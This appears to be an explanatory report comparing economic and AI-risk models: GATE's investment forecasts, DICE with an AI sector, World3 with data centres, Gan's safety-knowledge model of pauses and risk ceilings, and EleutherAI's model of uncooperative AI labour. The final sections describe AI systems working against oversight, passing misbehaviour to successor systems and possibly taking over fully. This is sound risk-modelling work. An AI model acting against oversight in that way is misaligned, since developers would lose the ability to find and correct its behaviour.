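- The best level of AI investment in 2025 is 25 trillion dollars, or 24 percent of world output.

Other economists expect far less. According to Potlogea and Ho, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 2 percent in total to US output over ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applies growth rates from nine sources, including Acemoglu and Epoch AI, to the US economy. By 2035, the resulting forecasts differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars.

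The investment figure is the easiest to check, and it is more than a hundred times the 200 billion dollars a year that Epoch AI enters as actual chip spending at the start of the simulation. Potlogea and Ho suggest that this gap may exist because AI companies capture only a small part of the benefits they create, because investors expect regulation or high taxes, or because GATE is wrong in ways that investors can see. They still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The evidence is weak, because the gap appears in the first simulated year and the model provides no way to tell whether the investors or the equations are wrong.

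Epoch AI tells users to treat the results as conditional on the assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and to rely on the general patterns more than on the numbers. In its report on its 2025 work, Epoch AI still listed calibration with real-world data as future work.

### The speed of adoption

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of 23 percent growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Output would have to rise by that much on average across the whole economy, which includes miners who dig ore by hand and people who clean homes. Building houses, running clinical trials and settling political disputes take years, however capable AI becomes.

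Figures on business use of AI support them. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), the share of businesses using AI in the European Union rose from 7.7 to 20.0 percent over four years. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it rose from 8.7 to 20.2 percent over two years. Both shares grew fast, by 27 and 52 percent a year, but even if the OECD rate continued, it would take almost four more years for every business to use AI. These shares are also weak evidence of how many tasks AI has taken over, because a business can count as a user when AI does only a small part of its work.

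GATE has no delay between ability and use. The planner can put AI to work on a task in the same year that AI becomes able to do it, as long as there is enough compute. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) gives an equation that could add a delay. It describes a country that imports AI technology and gradually catches up with the global frontier:

yearly change in the AI a country uses = s · (AI at the frontier − AI in use)

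The speed s depends on things like trade and the skills of the workforce. The same equation could describe how businesses within one economy adopt AI. If AI suddenly became able to do 30 percent of tasks and s were 0.2, businesses starting with no AI use would use it for about 5 percent of tasks after one year and 15 percent after three and a half years. In GATE, this delay would also make early investment less attractive because the returns would arrive later.

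Nobody knows the right value of s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that the field lacks models with validated parameters for how technical capability leads to changes in society. Even the first step, how AI's coding ability affects programmers' productivity, is hard to estimate.

Potlogea and Ho agree that 23 percent in 2027 is far too high, and they accept that GATE leaves out diffusion and the robots that manual work would require. Their reply is that growth still accelerates when they add other obstacles. They tested three together:

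- Research pays back less than its full benefit to society, so the planner does less of it.
- Investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks.
- Displaced workers cannot move to other tasks.

With all three in place, growth had reached 12 percent a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, by the time AI had automated 40 percent of tasks. Growth still became explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho also warn that a modeller who keeps adding obstacles until the results look normal may be building the conclusion into the model.

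That warning is reasonable, but none of the three obstacles makes a business wait before using AI that already works. The tests support the claim that widespread automation would greatly speed up growth, but give much less support to any particular date. Potlogea and Ho conclude that high confidence is unjustified, both for people who rule out explosive growth and for those who consider it certain.

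### What GATE leaves out

Epoch AI lists seven structural limitations:

- no technological progress outside AI
- a single measure of AI progress
- no need for training data
- only two extreme assumptions about displaced workers
- no competition between companies
- a fixed set of tasks
- missing bottlenecks, such as laws that reserve certain jobs for people

Neither this list nor the model's equations include an alignment level or any danger from AI, such as accidents, misuse or loss of control.

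GATE users can limit the size of training runs to imitate regulation. In the basic model, such a limit can only make people worse off, because the planner already follows the path that is best for consumers and the simulation contains no harm that a limit could prevent. The result would be the same however dangerous AI was, so it is not evidence against such regulation.

Golub points out this omission in a review for Epoch AI. AI research can benefit people who do not pay for it, but it also carries risks such as biological hazards, political instability and loss of control over weapons. The companies doing the research would bear only part of the harm, so slower development might be better for society. Some growth models weigh faster growth against the risk of catastrophe, but they represent AI in much less detail.

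GATE also keeps total factor productivity constant, although AI might raise it by helping scientists find better medicines, materials and production methods. The same workers and machines would then produce more, and some of the extra output would fund further research. Epoch AI left out this effect because growth would accelerate without bound under many settings, and the planner's method of comparing paths fails when future consumption is infinite. The omission probably makes GATE's growth projections too low.

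Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the model is too cautious about AI research as well. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt argues that its assumptions in effect leave out AI systems that outperform human researchers. Even the fastest preset scenario, at the 95th percentile, was much slower than Greenblatt's median expectation.

This follows from GATE's equations, in which progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much money the planner spends, and more capable AI does not increase the progress each dollar buys. GATE therefore has a detailed financial loop but almost none of the research loop that drives the AI Futures Model. Potlogea and Ho say that algorithms in GATE could improve by several factors of ten within a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 percent.

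### AI inside DICE

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, include the effect on total factor productivity that GATE leaves out. They add AI to DICE-2023 as a separate sector with its own capital, such as data centres. A planner decides how much to invest in it, and the AI capital then affects the rest of the model in five ways:

- It speeds up innovation, which raises productivity A.
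- It automates tasks, which raises γ, the weight of capital in production.
- Building and running it emits more carbon than other capital of the same value.
- AI applications reduce emissions elsewhere, so each unit of output releases less carbon.
- Better forecasts and warnings help people to adapt, which lowers the climate damage Ω.

Estimates of AI's economic effect differ so much that Ye and colleagues simulate two cases, one in which AI resembles earlier information technology and one in which it resembles the Industrial Revolution. The table shows the results under weak climate policy in every row except the last.

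| | DICE without AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes of CO2 | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1 °C | 0.8 °C |
| AI's economic gains lost to climate costs | – | about a fifth | about a quarter |
| Best AI investment in 2100, share of output | – | 3.3% | 5.1% |
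| The same, with warming limited to 2 °C | – | 3.7% | 12.7% |

AI increases emissions in both cases. In the milder one, faster economic growth adds 12.8 billion tonnes in 2100 and data centres add 9.9 billion, while AI applications save only about 8 billion. Counting just the electricity use of data centres would miss more than half of the added emissions.

In the simulation, strict climate policy encourages AI investment even though the industry pollutes (last two rows). Climate damage reduces what AI capital will earn later, so preventing it makes the investment more worthwhile. A carbon tax at the level that maximises welfare also preserves most of AI's benefits. It cuts the share of the gains lost to climate costs to 3.6 percent in the milder case and 1.1 percent in the stronger one.

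The model computes AI investment, output, emissions, temperature and damage together. Ye and colleagues set the strength of AI's effect on growth as an input, choosing values that make the two cases match their lower and upper estimates from earlier studies. The model does not represent chips, algorithms or levels of AI capability, and it counts only harm that comes through the climate.

GATE's planner invests 24 percent of output in AI immediately, while the planner in the milder DICE case invests about 2 percent in 2050. Both planners maximise consumer welfare, and the difference comes mostly from the modellers' assumptions about AI. Every task in GATE eventually becomes automatable, and nothing similar happens in the milder DICE case. A planner's choice of investment is therefore weak evidence of how powerful AI will be.

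### Data centres in World3

An older simulation, World3, produced the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report which warned that economic growth would run into the planet's limits. World3 follows population, industry, farming, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100, using fixed rules instead of a planner. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) adds data centres to the 2004 version of World3.

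The study's new variables make pollution rise as the world builds more data centres, and World3's existing feedbacks carry the effect into the rest of the simulation. The study focuses on the direct environmental effects of building and running data centres, so it does not estimate what AI adds to production or research. Guliyeva and colleagues supply the assumptions about how much pollution data centres cause.

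The simulation responded as they expected, and they conclude that World3 is a workable tool for studying AI's environmental effects. This finding is modest, because a rise in pollution after they added a new source of it confirms that the new link works but doesn't show how large the real effect is.

In 1973 Nordhaus, who later created DICE, criticised World3 for lacking statistical support. Jay Forrester, whose earlier work was the basis for World3, replied that its purpose was to explore feedbacks, not to make exact forecasts. GATE now faces the same criticism, and Epoch AI defends it in similar terms.

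World3 has a track record, unlike GATE, whose simulations begin only in 2025. Guliyeva and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison of World3's scenarios with data up to 2020. The two that fitted best were one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which new technology prevents it. Half a century of data had not settled which of these futures was more likely.

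## Alignment as a stock of safety knowledge that lowers the risk of catastrophe

GATE and the version of DICE with AI both leave out the danger that people lose control of AI. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* focuses on that danger and omits most of the economy. Its model follows one leading lab through the takeoff period, from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, and represents capability as an index that starts at 0 and ends at 1.

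The lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research raises the index, and safety research adds to the stock of safety knowledge, which consists of methods for aligning AI systems, looking inside them and testing them.

### The three equations

Capability rises at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(x · K)

- F is the capability index, and dF/dt is its rise per month.
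- K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months.
- x is the share of compute for capability research, normally 50 percent.
- φ(F) is the research productivity of an AI system with capability F. It grows tenfold between the start and the end of the period, which represents the research loop.

Because of the square root, halving the research share cuts the pace only to about 71 percent of what it was.

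Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ · (0.5 + 0.5 · √(s / 0.05))

Here s is the share of compute used for safety research, normally 5 percent. At that share the bracket equals 1, and S grows each month by σ, the *safety productivity*, which is 0.086 in the main scenario. Half of the normal growth needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns by studying systems it has already deployed. The other half depends on s, with diminishing returns.

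Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard rate:

λ = (h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt) · e^(−S)

The bracketed term is the monthly hazard the lab would face without safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of it that remains. Every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. A month of research at the usual share of compute adds 0.086, which removes 8.3 percent of the hazard in all later months. The table shows how the speed of learning depends on that share.

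| Share of compute for safety research | Knowledge gained per month | Months needed to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.043 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 0.086 | 8.0 |
| 55% | 0.186 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 0.236 | 2.9 |

Giving safety research twenty times its usual share of compute produces less than three times the knowledge. Total compute makes no difference in the main scenario, so a lab with eight times as many chips still adds 0.086 to its stock of safety knowledge each month from a 5 percent share. The tenth month of research, however, removes the same fraction of the hazard as the first. Gan's equation for safety has no term for easy ideas running out, unlike Jones's equation for capability.

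### The danger of operating and the danger of advancing

The hazard equation contains two kinds of danger, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State hazard*, h(F), is the danger of operating an AI system of a given capability for a month. The longer the system runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard*, k(F), is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability increases, regardless of how long the increase takes.

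Suppose a lab without safety knowledge raises capability from 0.5 to 0.6. Operating its systems during the advance carries a hazard of 0.1 a month, and the advance itself adds 0.2 in total. The cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 if the advance takes one month and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 if it takes two. Halving the speed halves the monthly hazard from the advance but doubles the time the lab faces it, so this part stays at 0.2. In symbols, the integral of k(F) · dF/dt over time equals the integral of k(F) over capability F, which does not depend on speed.

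Slowing capability research raises the risk of catastrophe unless the lab learns enough about safety in the extra time. Gan proves that if safety research produces no knowledge, a constant limit on research compute always raises the probability of catastrophe. In that case, cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute in the main scenario would raise the probability by 5.4 percentage points.

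*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same reasoning to argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-run survival more likely. In its basic model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. Moving faster leaves step hazard unchanged if the danger of an experiment does not depend on how many others are under way. The paper's 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero.

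They also give a counterexample in which safety tools improve over time, independently of technology, and speeding up technology can reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. Safety knowledge in Gan's main scenario also grows independently of technology, because a month of research at a given share adds the same amount however capable the lab's AI is. Whether slowing down technology helps therefore depends largely on whether safety improves with time or with technology.

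### Full speed

The lab reaches TED-AI after 18 months if it keeps its usual division of compute, which Gan calls full speed. The probability of catastrophe during those 18 months is 75 percent.

Capability takes 15.1 months to reach 0.5 and less than three more to reach 1, because compute and AI research ability both keep growing. The hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 per month, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. Out of 100 identical worlds, about 29 would be lost to catastrophe in the first 15 months and 46 in the last three, leaving 25.

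During this time, the lab's usual safety research adds 18 × 0.086 = 1.55 to the stock, which cuts the final system's hazard by 79 percent. Without that research, the final hazard would be 5.6 a month.

This concentration of danger is partly an assumption. Gan chose a hazard curve that puts three quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability scale, and split the danger equally between state and step hazard. The equations determine how quickly the lab passes through that half.

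### A twelve-month pause

Suppose the lab stops capability research for a year at the start, keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety, and then follows the normal path. To keep the example simple, Gan also holds the lab's compute constant during the pause. The effect on the probability of catastrophe takes four steps to calculate:

- **Knowledge.** Twelve months at 0.0861 add 1.03 to the stock.
- **Protection.** Since e^(−1.03) = 0.356, all later hazards shrink to 35.6 percent of their former size. The cumulative hazard of the normal path falls from 1.386 to 0.493.
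- **Waiting.** Operating the first system carries a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, which shrinks as the lab learns. Over the year it adds 0.018.
- **Total.** The cumulative hazard is 0.493 + 0.018 = 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) = 0.40.

In Gan's model, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan took both percentages from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and chose the value of σ that produces this drop, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work so well.

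With σ fixed, we can use the model to evaluate other pauses. If the lab moves its idle research compute to safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast. A one-year pause then adds 2.23 to the stock, and the probability falls to 15 percent instead of 40.

The value of a pause also depends on when it starts. For a short pause,

hazard saved per month = m · A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of operating the current system. The table applies this to the full-speed path, with 5 percent of compute for safety.

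| Start of the pause | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month of learning | Added by a month of waiting | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good because the lab is already operating a dangerous system and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

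### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for development

A regulator may want to limit both risk and delay. A *risk ceiling* limits the monthly hazard, which Gan sets at 0.0492 for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent for each. A *development deadline* limits how late any level of capability may arrive, here to 12 months. The deadline represents pressure from a foreign rival, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

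Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on safety productivity, which nobody has measured. A lower limit follows from simple arithmetic:

- Without safety knowledge, TED-AI would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
- To reduce the hazard by that factor, the lab needs at least ln 57 ≈ 4.05 units of knowledge.
- With all its compute on safety research, it gains 0.236 a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months.
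- The deadline allows 30 months, which is the normal 18 plus the 12 months of delay.

The lab can therefore still succeed if its productivity is as low as 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 of the fitted value. Below that, the lab cannot keep all the promises under any policy. Pausing, slowing down or reordering research cannot help, because the lab has to produce the knowledge and cannot produce it any faster.

In general,

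minimum productivity = ln(h(1) / ceiling) / (fastest learning × months available)

Halving the ceiling would add only 0.69 to the required knowledge, because that knowledge depends on the logarithm of the ceiling. This is about three more months of learning at the fastest rate.

A productivity of 0.57 may still not be enough, because the calculation assumes that safety research gets all the compute for 30 months, which leaves none for developing TED-AI, and it ignores step hazard.

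### Learning first, then repeating the normal path

To find a level of productivity that is certain to be enough, Gan constructs a policy called *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and capability stays at 0. The lab then follows the full-speed path exactly one year late.

The second stage needs a smaller share of the lab's compute because the total grows. After a year the lab has four times as many chips, so the research that originally took 50 percent of them takes only 12.5 percent. In the strictest version, the remaining 87.5 percent goes to safety research, and no chips serve customers until TED-AI arrives in month 30.

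At the fitted productivity, the lab gains 12 × 0.236 = 2.83 units of knowledge in the first stage and 18 × 0.223 = 4.02 in the second, for a total of 6.85. It needs 4.74, which is more than the 4.05 in the earlier calculation because a lab that advances at the normal pace also faces step hazard, which doubles the final hazard. The policy therefore works as long as productivity is at least 4.74 / 6.85 = 0.69 of the fitted value. Gan's results do not show whether any policy can keep both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

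At a productivity of 0.69, the probability of catastrophe under this policy is 8 percent. At the fitted productivity it is 2 percent.

The ceiling alone would guarantee much less. A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 1.48, or a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The table compares the main policies at the fitted productivity. All of them delay capability by about 12 months except full speed and the policy that takes compute only from customers.

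| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 75.0% |
| AI research may use only models from 21 months earlier | 68.2% |
| Ceiling, with the lab slowing down only when it reaches the limit | 64.5% |
| Pause from month 10, with all compute serving customers | 62.7% |
| More safety research, with compute taken from customers | 45.9% |
| Pause from month 1.5, with research compute moved to safety | 20.2% |
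| Fixed shares: 7.7% capability research, 25% safety, the rest for customers | 16.4% |
| Learn-then-replay, with all spare compute on safety | 2.0% |

The policies at the bottom of the table build a lot of safety knowledge before the dangerous months. Under the simple ceiling, the lab instead runs at full speed for about a year and starts its extra safety research with much less time left. Learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling and deadline with far lower risk, though it also takes all the compute away from customers.

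### What customers lose

Gan measures the value of the lab's services each month as the square root of their quality times the compute that serves customers. Quality rises tenfold during the takeoff period. The table shows the cost of three versions of learn-then-replay.

| Version | Lowest productivity at which it works | Catastrophe at fitted productivity | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
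|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, all spare compute on safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of learning, 40% on safety afterwards | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
| 12 months of learning, 5% on safety afterwards | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |

The middle version is the cheapest that meets both commitments if productivity equals the fitted value. A regulator who could rule out lower productivity would save customers about two thirds of the five-year cost, so better measurements of safety research would have direct economic value. The last version exceeds the ceiling at the fitted productivity, although its overall risk is low.

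The five-year losses look small because compute keeps growing. At full speed, five years of services are worth almost 14 times as much as two years, so the early period adds little to the total. Gan also values services as if the world were certain to survive. At full speed, the world has a 25 percent chance of reaching the end of the takeoff period. If the value of services were discounted for that risk, the strictest version would leave customers much better off than full speed.

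In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research gives the lab more time to learn, but delays when the lab finishes TED-AI and no longer needs its research chips. If those chips can then serve customers, the customers' share could jump from 45 to 95 percent. Delaying that jump would do more harm than having customers give up some compute during the takeoff period. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, delay does little harm, and capability research should contribute too. The threshold between the two cases is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period.

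The answer changes for a lab that spends more than 64 percent of its compute on research, because cutting research delays progress less when its share is large. Gan cites one leading lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. For such a lab, capability research would be the cheaper source even if all its chips could later serve customers.

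Less drastic policies reduce the risk less. If customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff period, and the lab does most of the extra safety research early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent without delaying capability. For the same loss of services, the best tested rule that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

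### Does early knowledge protect later systems?

Learning first works only if safety research on today's AI also helps with much stronger AI. In the main scenario, knowledge from the Automated Coder stage still applies in full to TED-AI. If half of that knowledge became useless by the TED-AI stage, the strictest version of learn-then-replay would need 1.07 times the fitted productivity instead of 0.69 times.

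The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI development late. It argues that fixed compute shares add most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak, and that time is more useful later, when smarter AI can help with alignment. It therefore prefers limits based on outside assessments of each company's risk. Gan's baseline gives the opposite ranking, with a catastrophe risk of 16.4 percent under fixed shares and 64.5 percent under the ceiling. But that baseline assumes a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage, which removes the main reason for waiting. Gan's ceiling also gives the lab no credit for choosing safer designs, which is one of the main benefits the AI Futures Project expects from risk assessments.

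*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a more detailed case for a late pause. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the system itself under controlled conditions, rather than only its weaker predecessors, and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it. Unlike Gan, Bostrom also counts deaths from disease and ageing during the delay.

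Gan partially tests this argument by letting safety productivity triple during the takeoff period. The best time to start a 12-month pause is still the very beginning. It moves to month 9.2 only when half of the early knowledge is also lost, in which case waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points more than pausing at once.

The two models also differ in how dangerous an AI system is during a pause. In Gan's model, the lab keeps operating its latest system, so a pause in month 17 carries a hazard of 0.18 a month. In Bostrom's, the pause comes before full deployment, while the system is in a constrained environment. If a lab could contain its latest system while studying it, and serve customers with an older one, w in the pause formula would be much smaller and late pauses would look better. The case for learning first therefore depends on how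 well a lab can contain an AI system it has not yet learned to align.

### Compute that grows under every policy

Over the 30 months of the strictest policy, compute grows 32-fold while the lab earns nothing from customers. Investors or a government would have to pay for the chips, but Gan's model does not include this funding because it has no financial loop.

The safety results depend only modestly on this growth. If compute stood still during the year of learning and then grew as usual, the lab would again need the full 50 percent for capability research, leaving 50 percent for safety. By Gan's equations, the lowest productivity at which the policy works would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78.

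Growing compute also makes pauses look safer, independently of any learning. After a 12-month pause, a lab that returns to its usual research share has four times the compute, so it passes through the dangerous levels faster. Even if safety research achieved nothing, an early pause would add 0.028 of hazard during the wait and avoid 0.201 afterwards, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points.

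This benefit exists only because Gan assumes that the danger of an advance does not depend on its speed. If a lab makes more mistakes when it races ahead, the extra compute could make the takeoff after a pause more dangerous. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that international agreements could leave a large amount of compute unused until the agreements collapse.

### Danger that ends with the takeoff period

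At full speed, the hazard reaches 1.20 a month just before the lab completes TED-AI, and then drops to zero. Gan has it drop because a TED-AI still under human control could help align its successors. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent also covers only the takeoff period.

The drop greatly changes the probabilities. Operating the system accounts for half of the final hazard, or 0.60 a month, and the lab would presumably go on operating it. If this state hazard continued and declined only through the usual safety research, it would add about 0.60 / 0.086 = 7 to the cumulative hazard, making catastrophe almost certain.

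The strictest version of learn-then-replay does better under continuing danger, because the lab finishes with much more knowledge. At the fitted productivity, continuing danger would raise the lab's risk of catastrophe from 2 to about 5 percent. At a productivity of 0.69, the risk would rise from 8 to about 39 percent, even though the lab had kept its promises on the ceiling and the deadline. Continuing danger strengthens the argument for building safety knowledge early, but a regulator who relied on those promises could badly underestimate the remaining risk.

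These figures still assume that capability stops at TED-AI. In the AI Futures Model, artificial superintelligence comes next, and a lab that built it would face new step hazards and a higher state hazard.

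## Alignment as the share of AI work that stays cooperative

In Gan's model, AI systems pass nothing on to the stronger systems that replace them. But labs increasingly use AI to build AI, so a flaw in one system can carry over into the next. EleutherAI built its model of AI governability around this inheritance. The model tracks what share of the AI labour that goes into building future AI is uncooperative.

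Behaviour counts as uncooperative if a thorough later audit would flag it as something the developers did not want and it tends to produce the same behaviour in later systems. EleutherAI applies this definition to tasks, not to whole AI systems, so a system that misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks adds 5 percent of its labour to the uncooperative pool and the rest to the cooperative one.

Today's misbehaviour mostly fails the second condition because it rarely spreads. EleutherAI still counts all of it, because it expects misbehaviour to get better at spreading, but admits that this is a crude way to represent that expectation. The model therefore starts with a larger pool of self-spreading misbehaviour than exists now.

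### The variables

The model measures labour by its contribution to AI progress. If AI labour equals human labour, removing the AI would halve the speed of progress. EleutherAI estimates that AI initially makes human developers about 20 percent faster, so AI labour starts at one fifth of human labour. Human labour then stays constant while AI labour grows.

Four quantities describe the state of the system:

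- q_u is the uncooperative share of AI labour, 5 percent at the start.
- q_c is the cooperative share, which is 1 − q_u.
- q_h is human labour divided by AI labour. It starts at 5 and halves every time AI labour doubles.
- O is the fraction of uncooperative behaviour that developers have found and fixed. It starts at 28 percent. Developers have found another 22 percent without fixing it yet, and the remaining half is unknown to them.

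The starting values are rough estimates from published audits and monitoring data.

### One step of the simulation

Take 100 units of AI labour at the start, of which 95 are cooperative and 5 uncooperative. Alongside them are 500 units of human labour. A step runs in this order:

1. Everyone builds new AI. If each unit of labour produces one unit of new AI labour, the total is 600, and 5 of these units come from the uncooperative pool.
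2. Some cooperative work goes wrong. People and cooperative AI accidentally produce uncooperative AI at a rate of 6.2 percent, which adds 0.062 × 595 = 36.9 units. The new uncooperative labour now comes to 41.9 units.
3. Developers correct what they can. They catch 28 percent of the 41.9 units, or 11.7. About 8.2 of these are thrown away, as when a filter blocks an output, and the other 3.5 become cooperative, as when retraining repairs a system. This leaves 30.2 uncooperative units out of 591.8.
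4. The labour pool renews itself. New labour is 5.1 percent uncooperative, so the share in the whole pool moves from 5 percent towards 5.1 percent.

EleutherAI calls the accidental production in the second step *leakage*. Leakage only reduces cooperation, because neglect is unlikely to make the next system more cooperative. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a similar effect in the laboratory, where safe models retrained repeatedly on their own safe answers could become unsafe.

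The equation for the uncooperative share is

dq_u/dσ = γ · (F_u / F − q_u)

with

F_u = (1 − O) · (k · (q_c + q_h) + q_u)

- F_u is the new uncooperative labour that remains after correction, and F is all the new labour that remains. In the example they are 30.2 and 591.8, or 0.302 and 5.918 per unit of existing AI labour.
- k is the rate of leakage, 0.062. The model allows different rates for people and AI, but the central estimate uses the same one for both.
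- γ is the speed of renewal, 1.75. It would be 1 if the pool only grew, and the replacement of old systems adds the other 0.75.
- σ measures time, and rises by 1 whenever AI labour grows 2.72-fold.

The last q_u in the second equation has no coefficient because EleutherAI assumes that both pools reproduce equally well before leakage and correction. It gives two reasons for this assumption but regards neither as decisive. New systems inherit most of their design and training from old ones, whatever their behaviour. Also, if systems in one pool find a good way to influence their successors, systems in the other can copy it.

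O, the fraction fixed, also changes with every step. People and cooperative AI raise it by finding and fixing misbehaviour. Growth in automation lowers it, because larger and more independent AI systems fail in ways that existing checks miss. Uncooperative AI lowers it further by working against oversight. In the central estimate, a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as effective at lowering O as a unit of cooperative labour is at raising it.

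In the model, correction never affects cooperative work by mistake, so the model cannot measure the losses that false alarms would cause under strict oversight.

### A clock that counts AI labour

Nobody knows how fast AI labour will grow, so EleutherAI measures time by the growth in AI labour instead of in months. Let Λ be the overall speed of AI development and A the amount of AI labour. Uncooperative labour then grows at the rate Λ · A · F_u, and all AI labour grows at the rate Λ · A · F. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels the unknown speed Λ and gives F_u / F.

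The uncooperative share therefore takes the same series of values in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, but on different dates. A one-unit change in σ takes about seven months if AI labour doubles every five months and over 14 months if it doubles every ten, and the uncooperative share changes by the same amount in both cases.

This works only if everything else in the model speeds up along with AI labour, and fixes for known misbehaviour might not. EleutherAI estimates that known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months while AI labour doubles every five, which makes the fix rate about 5 / 4 = 1.25 per unit of σ. If AI labour doubled every two and a half months instead and fixes took as long as before, the rate would fall to about 0.63. According to EleutherAI, a fix rate below the central value leads to full takeover by uncooperative AI.

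Takeoff speed can matter a great deal, but it cancels out of the model's equations, so a user would have to lower the fix rate by hand to see its effect. This is a practical concern because METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before.

Because of the choice of clock, the model also does not compute how fast capability grows. Growth in AI labour changes the uncooperative share, but the share affects growth only through the work discarded in the third step. By the model's equations, discarding this work removes about 1.4 percent of new AI labour at the start and 4 percent in the long run, which slows growth slightly. It also raises the uncooperative share a little, because discarded work adds nothing to the cooperative pool. However, EleutherAI found that its results depend only weakly on how much of the corrected work is discarded.

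EleutherAI's model also leaves out how companies and governments might respond to misbehaviour. A company that found widespread misbehaviour might use less AI or move chips to safety research, and a government might stop the project. In the model, AI labour keeps growing whatever the audits find.

### The central path

The table shows what happens under EleutherAI's central estimates if policy doesn't change. The times assume that AI labour keeps doubling every five months, and the share at equal labour follows from the model's equations.

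| AI labour relative to human labour | Time since the start | Uncooperative share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | about 1 year | about 6% |
| 10 | about 2.4 years | 10% |
| Thousands | more than 6 years | 20% |
| Unlimited | – | about 25% |

EleutherAI treats any path that goes above 10 percent as high-risk, though it calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. The central path crosses it when AI labour is about ten times human labour.

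The real world may already be past the first row. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up for Anthropic in November 2026, which corresponds to AI labour at 0.7 times human labour, about half a doubling short of equality.

In the central estimate, AI developers make no more mistakes than human developers, yet the uncooperative share rises. People in the model sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident, but never systematically. As they do less of the work, more of the new AI comes from the AI pool, including its uncooperative members. The next table shows the effect when 5 percent of the AI pool is uncooperative and developers have fixed 28 percent of misbehaviour.

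| AI labour relative to human labour | Human part of development work | Uncooperative share of new AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 9% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 8.0% |

If developers could keep fixing 28 percent of misbehaviour, the uncooperative share would rise through dilution alone and settle at about 16 percent. But as the uncooperative pool grows, fewer workers find and fix misbehaviour and more workers act against them, so the fraction fixed falls to about 19 percent. This decline accounts for the rest of the rise to 25 percent.

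The uncooperative share of the labour pool stops rising at 25 percent, where correction balances leakage. When 20 percent of the pool is uncooperative, the long-run equations make new labour 20.6 percent uncooperative. At 30 percent, new labour is slightly more cooperative than the pool. Because these differences are small, the climb from 20 to 25 percent is slow and there is little margin for error. EleutherAI warns that small changes in the settings turn the plateau into a full takeover.

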